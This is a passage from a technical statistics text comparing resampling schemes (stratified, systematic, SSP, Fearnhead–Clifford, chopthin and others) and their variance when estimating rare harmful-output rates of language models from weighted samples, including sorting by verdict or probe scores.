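For residual resampling, the expected numbers of copies are 1.2, 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Samples 1 and 2 each get one guaranteed copy, which leaves two random draws. The leftover expected copies are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, so each draw picks a harmful sample with probability (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The variance is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7/16 = 0.02625. Douc and colleagues recommend considering a variant that uses stratified instead of multinomial draws for the leftovers, which reduces the variance to 0.025.

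Systematic resampling has the lowest variance here. Its evenly spaced points select one harmful copy for 40% of the values of v between 0 and 1, and two for the other 60%, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.6/16 = 0.015. No scheme that returns four equally weighted copies can do better, because the number of harmful copies must be whole and average 1.6.

The example also contradicts the claim in Douc and colleagues' paper that a stratified count always lies within one of its expected value. The expected number of copies of sample 2 is 1.2, but stratified resampling produces none with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. *Negative association, ordering and convergence of resampling methods* (Gerber, Chopin and Whiteley, 2019) gives the correct limit, which is two. The variance proof does not depend on this claim.

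*Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (Flenghi and Jourdain, 2023) proves that the error of the resampled average is approximately normal for large samples, if the samples are independent and left in random order. The resampling part of the error's variance generally falls in proportion to 1/m, the same rate as for multinomial resampling. The theorem requires weights with a positive minimum and a finite maximum, and its variance formula includes neighbouring samples up to a distance equal to the maximum divided by the minimum. In the worked example, harmless outputs weigh about 2,500 times as much as harmful ones, so that distance would exceed the sample size of 500. The slice formula doesn't have this limitation, but an evaluator needs all the verdicts to compute it.

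### When systematic resampling fails

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), which applies particle methods to language models, describes systematic resampling as often the preferred choice in tracking and robotics. But the proof above does not cover it, because its draws all depend on one random number. Its low variance in the five-sample example is partly due to the order of the samples. With the same samples in the order 2, 4, 5, 1, 3, systematic resampling produces one, two or three harmful copies, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its variance rises to 0.04, while the stratified variance falls to 0.025.

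Douc and colleagues give a more serious counter-example. N samples alternate between two kinds, harmless and harmful. The harmful samples share a total weight ω, which is at least 1/2 but less than 1, so each weighs 2ω/N and each harmless sample weighs 2(1 − ω)/N. With m = N copies, the resampling variances are:

- multinomial: ω(1 − ω)/N
- stratified and residual: (2ω − 1)(1 − ω)/N
- systematic: (ω − 1/2)(1 − ω)

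The variance under systematic resampling does not depend on the sample size N. For example, with ω = 0.75 and N = 500, the expected number of copies of each harmful sample is 1.5. Systematic resampling makes either one copy of every harmful sample or two copies of every harmful sample, with equal probability. The harmful share after resampling is then either 0.5 or 1, while the correct share is 0.75. The standard deviation of the resampled share is 0.25, compared with 0.016 under stratified resampling.

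The failure comes from the alternating order of harmless and harmful outputs. Each harmless–harmful pair covers exactly two slices of the line, so the evenly spaced points fall in the same positions in all 250 pairs, and any error in one pair repeats in the rest. Stratified resampling draws a separate random number for each slice, so the errors in different pairs are independent and tend to cancel.

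Independently drawn outputs are unlikely to form such a regular pattern. An evaluator who alternated between two sources, such as the target model and the proposal in a defensive mixture, could come closer to it, although uneven weights would usually break the alignment. Shuffling the samples first is a simple precaution. In simulations of their counter-example, Douc and colleagues found that shuffling made systematic resampling perform much like stratified and residual resampling.

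Chopin and colleagues recommend instead putting all the samples with below-average weights before those with above-average weights, which takes less work than a full sort. For nearly equal weights, they found that systematic resampling with this ordering disturbed the sample less often than stratified resampling did, and it was among the best schemes in their experiments. The ordering would also fix the counter-example, because the harmful samples there have larger weights and would end up in a single block. But it won't always separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, since the two can have similar weights.

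### A scheme that converges in any order

Gerber and colleagues looked for a scheme that keeps each count as close to its expected value as systematic resampling does, without depending on a favourable order. They adapted a method of random rounding by Srinivasan and called the result SSP resampling, for Srinivasan Sampling Process. It works as follows:

1. Write down the expected number of copies, mWᵢ, for every sample.
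2. Take the first two numbers that are not whole. Move just enough from one to the other to make at least one of them whole, choosing the direction at random with probabilities that keep both expected values unchanged.
3. If one of the two is still not whole, pair it with the next such number. Otherwise, take the next two. Continue until every number is whole.

In the five-sample example, samples 1 and 2 both start with an expected 1.2 copies. One of them, chosen with equal probability, rises to 1.4 and the other falls to 1. The procedure then pairs the sample at 1.4 with sample 3, and so on. Every sample ends up with its expected number of copies rounded up or down, so sample 2 always gets at least one copy. Over all possible outcomes, the resampling variance is 0.02125.

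SSP produces negatively associated counts, which roughly means that extra copies of some samples tend to come with fewer copies of others. Formally, a quantity that rises with the counts in one group of samples never has a positive covariance with a quantity that rises with the counts in any separate group. Multinomial and stratified counts also have this property, but systematic counts do not. In the counter-example, all the harmful samples gain their extra copies together.

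Gerber and colleagues proved that the resampled set converges to the same distribution as the weighted sample, whatever the order of the samples, if the scheme is unbiased and its counts are negatively associated and stay close enough to their expected values. They also constructed a case in which systematic resampling fails to converge.

Their theorem is about samples in a continuous space, and texts are discrete. For a harm verdict, though, negative association still limits the variance. The number of harmful copies is the sum of the harmful samples' counts. Since no two counts have a positive covariance, the variance of this sum is at most the sum of the counts' variances. SSP rounds each expected count up or down, so each count's variance is at most 1/4. If m copies are drawn from N samples, the variance of the harmful share is therefore at most N/(4m²), which is 1/(4N) when m = N. It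 then falls to zero as N grows, whatever the order of the samples.

Gerber and colleagues left open whether SSP can ever have more variance than multinomial resampling. Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) had already proved that it cannot in *A comparison of pivotal sampling and unequal probability sampling with replacement*, which studies the same procedure under its survey-statistics name, pivotal sampling. Their result, applied to the leftovers alone, also means that SSP never has more variance than residual resampling. The guaranteed improvement over multinomial sampling can be small. Across 24,396 sets of probabilities for five units, the largest possible ratio of pivotal to multinomial variance ranged from 0.625 to 0.991.

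Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen also showed that the usual variance estimate for multinomial draws is, on average, too high for pivotal sampling. An evaluator who applies it to SSP draws will therefore tend to overstate the resampling variance, which is safer than understating it.

In one set of simulations by Gerber and colleagues, with a five-dimensional Gaussian model, 8,192 particles and a well-matched proposal, the variance was about 20% higher under unsorted stratified resampling than under SSP. No theorem shows that SSP always beats stratified resampling. Gerber and colleagues recommend SSP over systematic resampling because the two behave similarly, but only SSP has been proven to converge whatever the order of the particles.

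### Leaving the weights unequal

All the schemes so far return equally weighted copies, which forces them to round. A sample that expects 1.2 copies cannot get exactly 1.2. Schemes that return unequal weights avoid some of this error. Finke, Johansen and colleagues (2026), in *Resampling in conditional SMC algorithms*, set out a general framework for such schemes. In its standard form, every sample with a positive weight must have some chance of selection, and each copy of sample i gets the weight

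Wᵢ / (expected number of copies of sample i).

The weighted average then stays correct in expectation. If the expected number is mWᵢ, this gives the familiar equal weight of 1/m.

Fearnhead and Clifford (2003), in *On-line inference for hidden Markov models via particle filters*, introduced a scheme of this kind that is optimal by one measure. Fearnhead and Liu (2007) restate it in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*. To reduce N samples to m:

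1. Find the threshold α for which Σ min(1, Wᵢ/α) = m.
2. Keep every sample whose weight is at least α, with its weight unchanged.
3. Fill the remaining places from the lighter samples by systematic resampling, and give each one selected the weight α.

In the five-sample example, α is 0.2. Samples 1, 2 and 4 keep their weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The last place goes to sample 3 or sample 5 with equal probability, at weight 0.2. The estimated harmful share is therefore 0.3 or 0.5, and its variance is 0.01, below the minimum of 0.015 for four equally weighted copies. The scheme also never selects the same sample twice, so an evaluator choosing outputs to grade spends no places on duplicates.

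The optimal resampling scheme minimises the expected sum of squared changes in the weights among unbiased schemes, but it is not necessarily the best scheme for estimating a harm rate. Its criterion ignores which outputs were judged harmful. In a sample from a proposal that favours harmful outputs, those outputs usually have very small weights, so the scheme is most likely to drop them.

Fearnhead and Clifford's scheme cannot copy a heavy sample, which is a disadvantage in a particle filter, where copies later develop separately. Gandy and Lau (2015) address this in *The chopthin algorithm for resampling*. Chopthin limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights it returns to a chosen value η. It thins out light samples as Fearnhead and Clifford do, leaves moderate weights roughly unchanged, and splits heavy samples into several lighter copies. In Gandy and Lau's particle-filter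 simulations, it consistently outperformed the standard schemes. Ahmadi and colleagues show that with η = 3 + √8, or about 5.8, the effective sample size after resampling is at least half the number of copies. In the five-sample example, chopthin splits nothing and gives the same variance of 0.01.

Ahmadi and colleagues apply chopthin to the partial outputs of diffusion language models, which fill in masked text in several places at once. They also raise very low weights to a minimum before resampling, to give unpromising partial answers a chance to recover. For one model on a set of school mathematics problems, the two changes together increased the number of surviving lineages (groups of partial answers descended from the same starting copy) from 5.2 to 10.0 out of 16.

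They set the minimum weight at 1/N of the largest weight. This introduces some bias, which is acceptable for their aim of finding correct answers but can be severe when estimating a harm rate. In the worked example, if the 500 finished outputs have equal weights within the harmful and harmless groups, the minimum would raise every harmful weight from 0.0005 to 0.0025 and make the estimated harm rate five times too high. Chopthin itself is unbiased, so an evaluator can use it without the minimum.

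### Cost and guarantees

Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer one scheme over another. Hol, Schön and Gustafsson (2006), in *On Resampling Algorithms for Particle Filters*, found that all four standard schemes take time proportional to the number of samples. Systematic resampling was the fastest and stratified resampling was slightly slower, but every scheme took at most a few milliseconds for 4,000 particles. In their aircraft-tracking test, the choice made no significant difference to the filter's accuracy. Gandy and Lau found that chopthin took between four and five times as long as systematic resampling, but even this is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to generate the outputs.

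An evaluator can therefore choose a scheme by the guarantee it provides. If the order of the samples is arbitrary and the copies must have equal weights, stratified and SSP resampling are the safest choices. The last column of the table gives the resampling variance for the five-sample example in its original order.

| Scheme | Cost | Guarantee | Effect of order | Variance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
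| Multinomial | Linear | Unbiased | None | 0.06 |
| Residual | Linear | Never more variance than multinomial | None | 0.02625 |
| Stratified | Linear | Never more variance than multinomial | Changes the variance; guarantee holds in any order | 0.04 |
| Systematic | Linear, fastest | Each count within one of its expected value; no limit relative to multinomial variance | Can stop the variance from falling as N grows | 0.015 |
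| SSP | Linear | Never more variance than multinomial or residual; each count within one of its expected value | Changes the variance; guarantee holds in any order | 0.02125 |
| Fearnhead–Clifford | Linear with a fast search for α | Smallest expected squared change in the weights | Affects the draws among light samples | 0.01 |
| Chopthin | Linear, four to five times systematic | Limited ratio between weights | Affects the thinning and splitting | 0.01 |

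## Sorting the samples before stratified resampling

Only slices with both harmful and harmless weight add resampling variance, so an evaluator can reduce that variance by reordering the samples before cutting the line into slices. Sorting by the right score gives the lowest variance of any scheme in a broad class. But even a perfect sort barely reduces the variance when all the harmful outputs together weigh less than one slice.

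### What the optimality theorem covers

Let φ(x) be any number attached to an output, such as its verdict or a severity score. The evaluator wants the average of φ over the m resampled copies to stay close to its weighted average over the original samples. Li and colleagues compare all schemes that make m independent draws, return equally weighted copies and give sample i an expected mWᵢ copies. Each scheme corresponds to a resampling matrix, the table of draw probabilities from the previous section.

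The theorem concerns samples that are themselves numbers. If the evaluator sorts them by value, in either direction, and then applies stratified resampling, the average of the copies has the lowest resampling variance any resampling matrix can achieve. For any other quantity φ, the best sort key is φ itself. Webber (2019) had already proved this in *Unifying Sequential Monte Carlo with Resampling Matrices*, and described it as the first proof that sorting can produce an optimal resampling scheme.

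Webber also considered schemes in which the number of copies varies at random. Allowing this variation does not lower the minimum for a quantity that is never negative, such as a harm verdict.

### The staircase matrix and the exchange argument

In the five-sample example, the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, samples 2 and 5 are harmful, and m = 4. Sorting by verdict puts samples 1, 3 and 4 first. The order within each group does not affect the variance of the harmful share, so the harmful samples can follow in the order 5, 2. The resampling matrix is then:

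| Draw | Sample 1 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 (harmful) | Sample 2 (harmful) | Harmful share f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | | 0 |
| 3 | | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | | | | | 1 | 1 |

The non-zero entries run from the top left to the bottom right like a staircase. Li and colleagues define a staircase matrix by two conditions:

- The non-zero entries in every row and every column are next to one another.
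- If an upper row can pick a sample on the right, no lower row can pick a sample further to the left.

Stratified resampling always produces a staircase matrix, and only one staircase matrix exists for a given order and set of weights. Proving the theorem therefore only requires showing that the best matrix for sorted samples is a staircase matrix.

The proof uses an exchange. The variance formula in the previous section has a fixed part minus a multiple of Σ gₖ², where gₖ is the expected value of draw k, so the best matrix is the one with the largest Σ gₖ². Number the draws so that their expected values increase. Suppose that a matrix breaks the second condition, so that draw a can pick a high-valued sample while a later draw b can pick a lower-valued one. Move a probability α of the high-valued sample from a to b, and the same probability of the low-valued sample from b to a. All the row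 and column totals stay the same, so the new matrix is still valid. If the two samples differ in value by Δ, then gₐ falls by αΔ and g_b rises by αΔ, and the sum of squares changes by

2αΔ(g_b − gₐ) + 2α²Δ².

This is positive because g_b is at least gₐ. The exchange therefore lowers the variance, so the original matrix did not minimize it. Such an exchange is possible for every matrix except a staircase matrix.

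Two exchanges are enough to sort the five-sample example. In its original order, the harmful shares of the four slices are 0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and the variance is 0.04.

1. Slice 2 contains 0.2 of harmless sample 1, and slice 3 contains 0.4 of harmful sample 2. Swapping 0.2 of each makes slice 2 entirely harmful and lowers the harmful share of slice 3 to 0.2. The variance falls to 0.025.
2. Slice 3 still contains 0.2 of sample 2. Swapping this for 0.2 of harmless sample 4 from slice 4 makes slice 3 entirely harmless and raises the harmful share of slice 4 to 0.6. The variance falls to 0.015.

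The result is the matrix in the table, with its rows in a different order.

Li and colleagues also show that sorted stratified resampling minimises the expected squared energy distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Their proof implies that if a judge gives severity scores instead of verdicts, sorting by severity minimises the variance of the share of copies above every cut-off at once. The evaluator can therefore sort before deciding which scores count as harmful.

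The restriction to independent draws matters for some quantities. Suppose four equally weighted samples have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we draw two copies. Sorted stratified resampling picks one of the two lower values and one of the two higher ones, so the variance of the average is 0.125. A scheme that picks either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, with equal probability, also gives each sample half a copy in expectation, but its average is always exactly 2.5. The theorem does not cover this scheme, because the second draw depends on the first. Dependence can also increase the variance. Systematic resampling of the sorted samples picks either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, which doubles the variance to 0.25. Li and colleagues leave the study of schemes with dependent draws open.

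### Sorting by the harm verdict

Once the evaluator has sorted the samples by verdict, all the harmful weight lies at one end of the line. Write H for the harmful share of the total weight. The harmful block covers mH slices, so at most one slice is mixed, and its harmful share f is the fractional part of mH. The slice formula then gives

sorted stratified resampling variance = f(1 − f)/m² ≤ 1/(4m²).

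After sorting, the variance of the harmful share is zero if mH is a whole number. Multinomial resampling has a variance of H(1 − H)/m, which falls much more slowly as m grows. With H = 0.4 and m = 1,001, the standard deviation is 0.015 with multinomial resampling and 0.0005 with sorted stratified resampling.

For harm verdicts, this is the rounding minimum from the previous section, so no scheme that returns m equally weighted copies can do better, even with dependent draws. Systematic resampling reaches the same minimum after sorting by verdict, because the harmful samples form a single block. More generally, sorting also removes the failure from the previous section. Gerber and colleagues proved that systematic resampling converges when the samples are sorted by value, or along a Hilbert curve if they have several coordinates.

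### Harmful weight below one slice

If H is less than 1/m, the harmful outputs fill only part of one slice, and f equals mH. The variance becomes

H(1 − mH)/m,

compared with H(1 − H)/m for multinomial resampling. The ratio of the two is (1 − mH)/(1 − H), which is close to one when mH is small. In the worked example with 500 outputs and a harm rate of 0.0001, H is about 0.0001. With 500 copies, mH is 0.05, and a perfect sort removes only 5% of the multinomial variance. The resampled set contains one harmful copy in 5% of draws and none in the rest.

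The table gives the standard deviation of the resampled harmful share, as a percentage of H, for different numbers of copies. An evaluator can draw more copies than there are samples.

| Copies m | Expected harmful copies mH | Multinomial | Sorted stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 447% | 436% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 141% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 15,000 | 1.5 | 82% | 33% |
| 105,000 | 10.5 | 31% | 4.8% |

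Sorting starts to help substantially when the number of resampled copies, m, reaches about 1/H, where H is the target model's harmful-output rate. About that many plain samples from the target model would contain one harmful output on average. Because the copies are equally weighted, the harmful share among them must be a multiple of 1/m, so if H is far below 1/m, the estimate must be zero most of the time.

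For any sort order, stratified resampling has at most the variance of multinomial resampling and at least the variance it has when the samples are perfectly sorted. With 500 copies and H = 0.0001, its variance is therefore between 95% and 100% of the multinomial value.

Removing the randomness does not help either. Gerber and colleagues show that taking the midpoint of every slice of the sorted line minimizes the largest difference between the original and resampled distribution functions, keeping it to at most 1/(2m). But if H is below 1/(2m), no midpoint falls in the harmful block, so the estimated harm rate is always zero. Schemes that return unequal weights avoid this limit because a harmful output can keep a weight much smaller than 1/m. Li and colleagues leave open how best to trade lower resampling variance against less balanced weights.

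### Imperfect sort keys

An evaluator who has not yet graded the outputs can't sort by the verdict and needs a cheaper score θ that predicts it. Webber derived an upper bound on the error for this case. In large samples, resampling adds at most the part of the variance that the sort key does not explain. For a harm verdict, let s(θ) be the harmful share of the weight among outputs with score θ. The bound on the resampling variance is then

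(1/m) · (weighted average of s(θ)(1 − s(θ))).

If the score gives no information about whether an output is harmful, s equals H everywhere and the bound is the multinomial variance. If the score separates harmful from harmless outputs perfectly, s is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. The one mixed slice still adds a small variance, but the large-sample formula omits it because it shrinks in proportion to 1/m².

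Rare harm makes great demands on the score. Consider a simple filter that flags outputs holding 90% of the harmful weight, along with some of the harmless weight. Sorting puts the flagged outputs after the others. The formula gives these reductions relative to multinomial variance:

| Harmful share of weight H | Filter flags 30% of harmless weight | Filter flags 1% of harmless weight |
|---|---|---|
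| 0.1 | 14% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 42% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

At H = 0.0001, even the better filter flags over 100 times as much harmless weight as harmful weight, so the slices of flagged outputs at the end of the line are still almost entirely harmless. To halve the variance at this value of H, the filter would have to flag no more than about 7 in 100,000 of the harmless outputs by weight. These error rates apply to the weighted sample, which represents the target model, and may be quite different from the filter's error rates on the proposal's unweighted outputs.

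The scores could come from a linear probe, which computes a score from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes probes for 55 kinds of harm, each trained on ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones. The probes accurately separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones on held-out data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. But they score only the prompt, so outputs that all answer the same prompt would get the same score. To sort those outputs, the evaluator needs a probe that scores the outputs themselves.

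*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes for harmful requests under harder conditions. In four model families, probes trained on a base model ranked requests about equally well on two models derived from it. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The threshold failure doesn't affect sorting, which uses only the order of the scores. The false alarms are a more serious problem, since a refusal may repeat much of the wording of a harmful request. If a probe for outputs made errors at a similar rate, sorting by its scores would help about as much as in the table's middle column.

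The AUC, a common measure of a probe's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. The better filter in the table has an AUC of 0.945 but removes less than 1% of the variance at H = 0.0001. The variance depends directly on the harmful share of the weight at each score, so an evaluator should estimate that share instead.

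A poor sort key only wastes the effort of sorting, because the guarantees of stratified resampling hold in any order. Webber also recommends the residual scheme with stratified leftovers, whose error bound is never higher than that of ordinary stratified resampling with the same key. In the five-sample example, the residual scheme has lower variance in the original order, but the two schemes have equal variance after sorting by verdict. The residual scheme therefore offers some protection against a bad order.

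For partly written outputs, which have no verdict yet, the ideal key is the prefix value, and the evaluator has to estimate it.

### Sorting by many features at once

An evaluator might have many features for each output instead of a single score, such as the numbers in a model's internal representation of the text. Outputs described by many features have no natural order, but a Hilbert curve can provide one. The curve passes through every point of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube. Its construction divides the cube into smaller and smaller subcubes and visits neighbouring subcubes in turn. To sort the samples, the evaluator scales each feature to lie between 0 and 1, finds each sample's position along the curve, and arranges the samples by position.

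Points that are close together on the curve are close together in the cube. If the whole curve has length 1, two points separated by a length t along it in d dimensions are at most 2√(d + 3) · t^(1/d) apart in the cube. However, some neighbouring points in the cube are far apart on the curve.

Li and colleagues use this property to limit the resampling variance for any function φ that is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The argument has three steps:

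1. The samples in slice k lie on a stretch of the curve of some length tₖ, so φ varies by at most 2L√(d + 3) · tₖ^(1/d) within the slice.
2. The variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range, so the draw from slice k has variance at most L²(d + 3) · tₖ^(2/d).
3. The lengths add up to at most 1, and for d of at least 2 the sum of these limits is largest when every length is 1/m. Adding the m terms and dividing by m² gives

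resampling variance ≤ (d + 3)L² / m^(1+2/d).

In one dimension, sorting the samples by value bounds the error by L²/(4m²) times their squared range. In 1996, Kitagawa conjectured from numerical tests that sorting one-dimensional samples makes the error fall in proportion to 1/m², and Gerber and colleagues later confirmed this. For d dimensions, they obtained a bound of order m^(−(1+1/d)) and conjectured that the Hilbert curve gives the best ordering. Li and colleagues improved the exponent to 1 + 2/d and proved that no other ordering can improve it.

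Their proof places m samples on a regular grid and gives half of them twice the weight of the others. Many slices must then contain parts of two different samples, whatever order the evaluator puts the samples in. Neighbouring grid points are m^(−1/d) apart, so the two samples in a mixed slice differ by at least that much in some coordinate. Adding up the variances from these slices shows that, for at least one coordinate, the resampling variance is at least 1/(27d) · m^(−(1+2/d)). This is consistent with the theorem about sorting by φ, because an evaluator who knows which coordinate matters can sort by it and get a variance of order 1/m², but no single order works that well for every coordinate.

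Other work on the same curve found matching rates. In *Extensible grids*, He and Owen (2014) used it to spread n points through a d-dimensional cube for numerical integration, and found a variance of order n^(−1−2/d) for Lipschitz functions. In *Asymptotic Normality of Extensible Grid Sampling*, He and Zhu (2017) proved that with a related set of points, the variance cannot fall faster than this for any smooth, non-constant function.

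The Hilbert bound improves on the usual 1/m rate by a factor of m^(−2/d), which approaches one as the number of dimensions d grows. The constant d + 3 weakens the bound further. For a function with values between 0 and 1, the multinomial variance is at most 1/(4m), and the Hilbert bound is lower than this only if m exceeds (4(d + 3)L²)^(d/2). With L = 1, that requires more than 20 copies in two dimensions, about 5,800 in five and 380 million in ten. The actual variance may be much lower than the bound, but in high dimensions the bound does not guarantee this.

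In the Gaussian simulations described earlier, Gerber and colleagues found that Hilbert sorting had a modest benefit in five dimensions. The variance of the filter's estimate was about 40% higher with unsorted stratified resampling. Part of that variance comes from the random motion of the particles, which sorting cannot remove. For continuous bounded functions, the contribution of Hilbert-sorted resampling to the filter's error becomes negligible as the number of particles grows, but Webber warns that its size is hard to estimate in finite samples. Hilbert-sorted resampling remains a standard point of comparison, for example in the simulations of *Free-support Wasserstein Resampling in Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026).

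### Why a harm verdict benefits less

A harm verdict is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between harmless and harmful outputs. He and Owen also studied functions with such jumps. Slices of the curve that lie wholly on one side of the boundary contribute no variance, because the verdict is constant on them. If the boundary is regular enough to have finite area, the number of slices that cross it grows in proportion to m^(1−1/d). Each adds at most 1/(4m²) to the variance, so the total is of order m^(−(1+1/d)), which is smaller than 1/m by a factor of only m^(1/d).

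The table shows both factors for m = 1,000, without the constants.

| Dimensions d | Lipschitz function, m^(−2/d) | Function with a jump, m^(−1/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 4,096 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The last row is a typical width for a language model's internal representation, and at that width sorting along a Hilbert curve offers essentially no guaranteed gain. The factors for a function with a jump may also overstate the gain for text. He and Owen's result concerns points spread evenly through a cube, whereas resampling works with a fixed set of unevenly weighted outputs. The boundary between harmful and harmless text may be very irregular too, since changing one number in a set of instructions can make them useless.

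Li and colleagues note that the effective dimension may be lower than the number of features. If φ depends on only a few coordinates, the evaluator should sort by those alone, and if the samples lie close to a flat subspace, project them onto it before sorting. Language-model representations appear to vary in far fewer directions than their width suggests. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives estimates of 5 to 38 dimensions for representations 768 to 4,096 numbers wide. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the estimates for six models peaked at about 19 to 22, or 1–3% of the width.

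According to the table, even 20 dimensions would leave at least half the variance with 1,000 copies. Reducing the representations to 20 dimensions would also be difficult, because a set of representations can be locally 20-dimensional but curved. Projecting such a set onto 20 fixed directions would place some very different outputs close together.

A single score can recover much more if it predicts the verdict well. The evaluator could grade a small batch of outputs, fit a model that predicts the probability of harm from several features, and sort the rest by that prediction. For a given set of features, the best key is the harmful share of the weight among outputs with those features, because it leaves the least unexplained variance. The predicted probabilities do not need to be accurate, because any score that puts the outputs in the same order gives the same slices.

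With only two or three features, sorting along a Hilbert curve is a reasonable alternative. It does not depend on a fitted model, so it can still separate harmful outputs that such a model would score too low. With three features and 1,000 copies, the factor for a function with a jump is 0.1, although the constants may offset part of that gain.

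## Resampling finished outputs that are already graded

Once the judge has graded all 500 finished outputs in the worked example, the evaluator could report the weighted estimate directly, or first resample the outputs into an equally weighted set and report the share of that set that is harmful. Resampling at this point can only add error, and it adds a lot when the harm is rare.

### Why resampling cannot help here

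Let A be the harmful share of m resampled copies, which averages μ̃ over repeated draws from the same graded sample. The law of total variance splits the variance of A into two parts:

Var(A) = Var(μ̃) + average resampling variance,

where the average runs over all the graded samples that the evaluator might have drawn. The first part is the error that the weighted estimate already had. Resampling cannot reduce it, because the copies contain no new outputs and no new verdicts. The second part is an average of variances, so it is never negative. A better resampling scheme brings it closer to zero, but no scheme can bring it below zero. Resampling also leaves the small bias of μ̃ unchanged, so the mean squared error grows by the same amount as the variance.

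Statisticians who work on particle filters make the same point. Douc and Moulines, in *Limit theorems for weighted samples with applications to Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, write that unbiased resampling "can only increase the variability" of the estimate. *On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting* (2012) therefore recommends computing the quantities of interest before resampling. Gerber and colleagues call sorted stratified resampling optimal for large samples, but only because its contribution to the error vanishes, and no scheme can do better than that.

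Particle filters accept this loss because resampling helps in later steps. *Particle approximation improvement of the joint smoothing distribution with on-the-fly variance estimation* (2011) recommends resampling for a similar reason. It shows that an equally weighted set of starting points is less efficient than the weighted one, but each copy then starts its own Markov chain, and more of the chains start in useful places. Finished outputs have no later step in which copies could diverge.

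The argument assumes that the evaluator already has a verdict for every output. If some outputs are ungraded, μ̃ is not available, and choosing which outputs to grade is a different problem.

### The loss in the worked example

As the previous section showed, a resampled set of 500 copies contains no harmful output about 95% of the time. So an evaluator who started with about 100 harmful outputs will usually report a harm rate of zero.

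*Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Chopin, 2004) shows how much variance multinomial resampling adds in large samples. When it draws N copies from N samples, the variance of the estimate rises by the variance of the measured quantity under the target distribution, divided by N. For a harm verdict, the variance under the target distribution is μ(1 − μ), the same as the variance of one plain sample. An estimate from 500 copies drawn by multinomial resampling is therefore no more precise than one from 500 plain outputs of the target model, however good the proposal was.

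The table shows the relative standard error for two proposals with a hit rate of 0.2. In the first, all harmful outputs have the same weight. In the second, coverage is uneven and χ² is 100. Harmless outputs have equal weights in both.

| Estimate | Equal harmful weights | χ² = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, dividing by N (μ̂) | 8.9% | 100% |
| Weighted, dividing by the total weight (μ̃) | 11% | 101% |
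| 500 copies, multinomial resampling | 447% | 458% |
| 500 copies, stratified resampling sorted by verdict | 436% | 436% |
| 500 plain outputs from the target model | 447% | 447% |

Multinomial resampling multiplies the variance of μ̃ by about 20 when coverage is uneven and by about 1,600 when the harmful weights are equal. The second factor is larger because the better proposal has a lower variance before resampling. Sorting changes little because the harmful weight fills only a twentieth of one slice. The sorted set contains one harmful copy or none, and the probability of one averages 0.05 for both proposals, so the two proposals have the same error.

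Drawing more copies reduces the noise that resampling adds. If the harmful outputs all have equal weights, reducing the added variance to a tenth of the variance of μ̃ would take about 8 million copies with multinomial resampling, or about 140,000 with sorted stratified resampling. The weighted estimate has no resampling noise.

Reweighting alone provides the full benefit of the proposal. Angell and colleagues do not resample. They applied extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to their estimates for individual prompts to predict the average and worst-case harm on untested prompts. Resampling each prompt's outputs to 500 copies would have removed much of the information needed for this prediction, because every estimated rate would have been a multiple of 0.002 and most of the rates near 0.0001 would have become zero.

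### How normalised weights can lose the harm rate

Resampling has a second problem, which would remain even if the draws added no noise. It uses normalised weights, which preserve only the weights' relative sizes.

With the ideal proposal described earlier, every output is harmful and has the weight μ = 0.0001, so μ̂ is exact. But the normalised weights are all 1/500 and every verdict is 1, so μ̃ is 1. Any resampled set is also entirely harmful, and an evaluator who reports its harmful share as the harm rate will overstate that rate 10,000-fold.

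The ideal proposal breaks the condition that a proposal for μ̃ must also cover harmless outputs.

p(x)h(x) can also be treated as an unnormalised distribution over harmful outputs. Its total is μ, so the harm rate is its normalising constant. Naesseth and colleagues show that the mean of the unnormalised weights is an unbiased estimate of such a constant. Normalising the weights discards that mean, and with the ideal proposal only that mean contains the harm rate.

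The repair is the correction mentioned earlier, which uses the original sample's average weight, w̄ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ:

repaired estimate = w̄ · A.

With the graded sample held fixed, the repaired estimate averages w̄μ̃ over repeated draws, which equals μ̂. For the ideal proposal, this gives 0.0001 × 1, the correct answer. The repair removes the error from normalisation but not the variance from resampling. In the worked example, w̄ is close to one, so the repair changes almost nothing and the estimate is still zero in about 95% of runs.

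A nearly ideal proposal can be worse than either of these cases. Suppose that 99% of its outputs are harmful and that weights are equal within each group. A sample of 500 then contains about five harmless outputs, each with a weight near 100, and 495 harmful ones with a combined weight of about 0.05. Resampling produces about 100 copies of each harmless output and usually no harmful ones. In 0.7% of runs, the original sample contains no harmless outputs, so μ̃ is 1. If 99.9% of the proposal's outputs are harmful, this happens in 61% of runs. By contrast, μ̂ has a relative standard error of 0.45% when 99% of outputs are harmful and 0.14% when 99.9% are.

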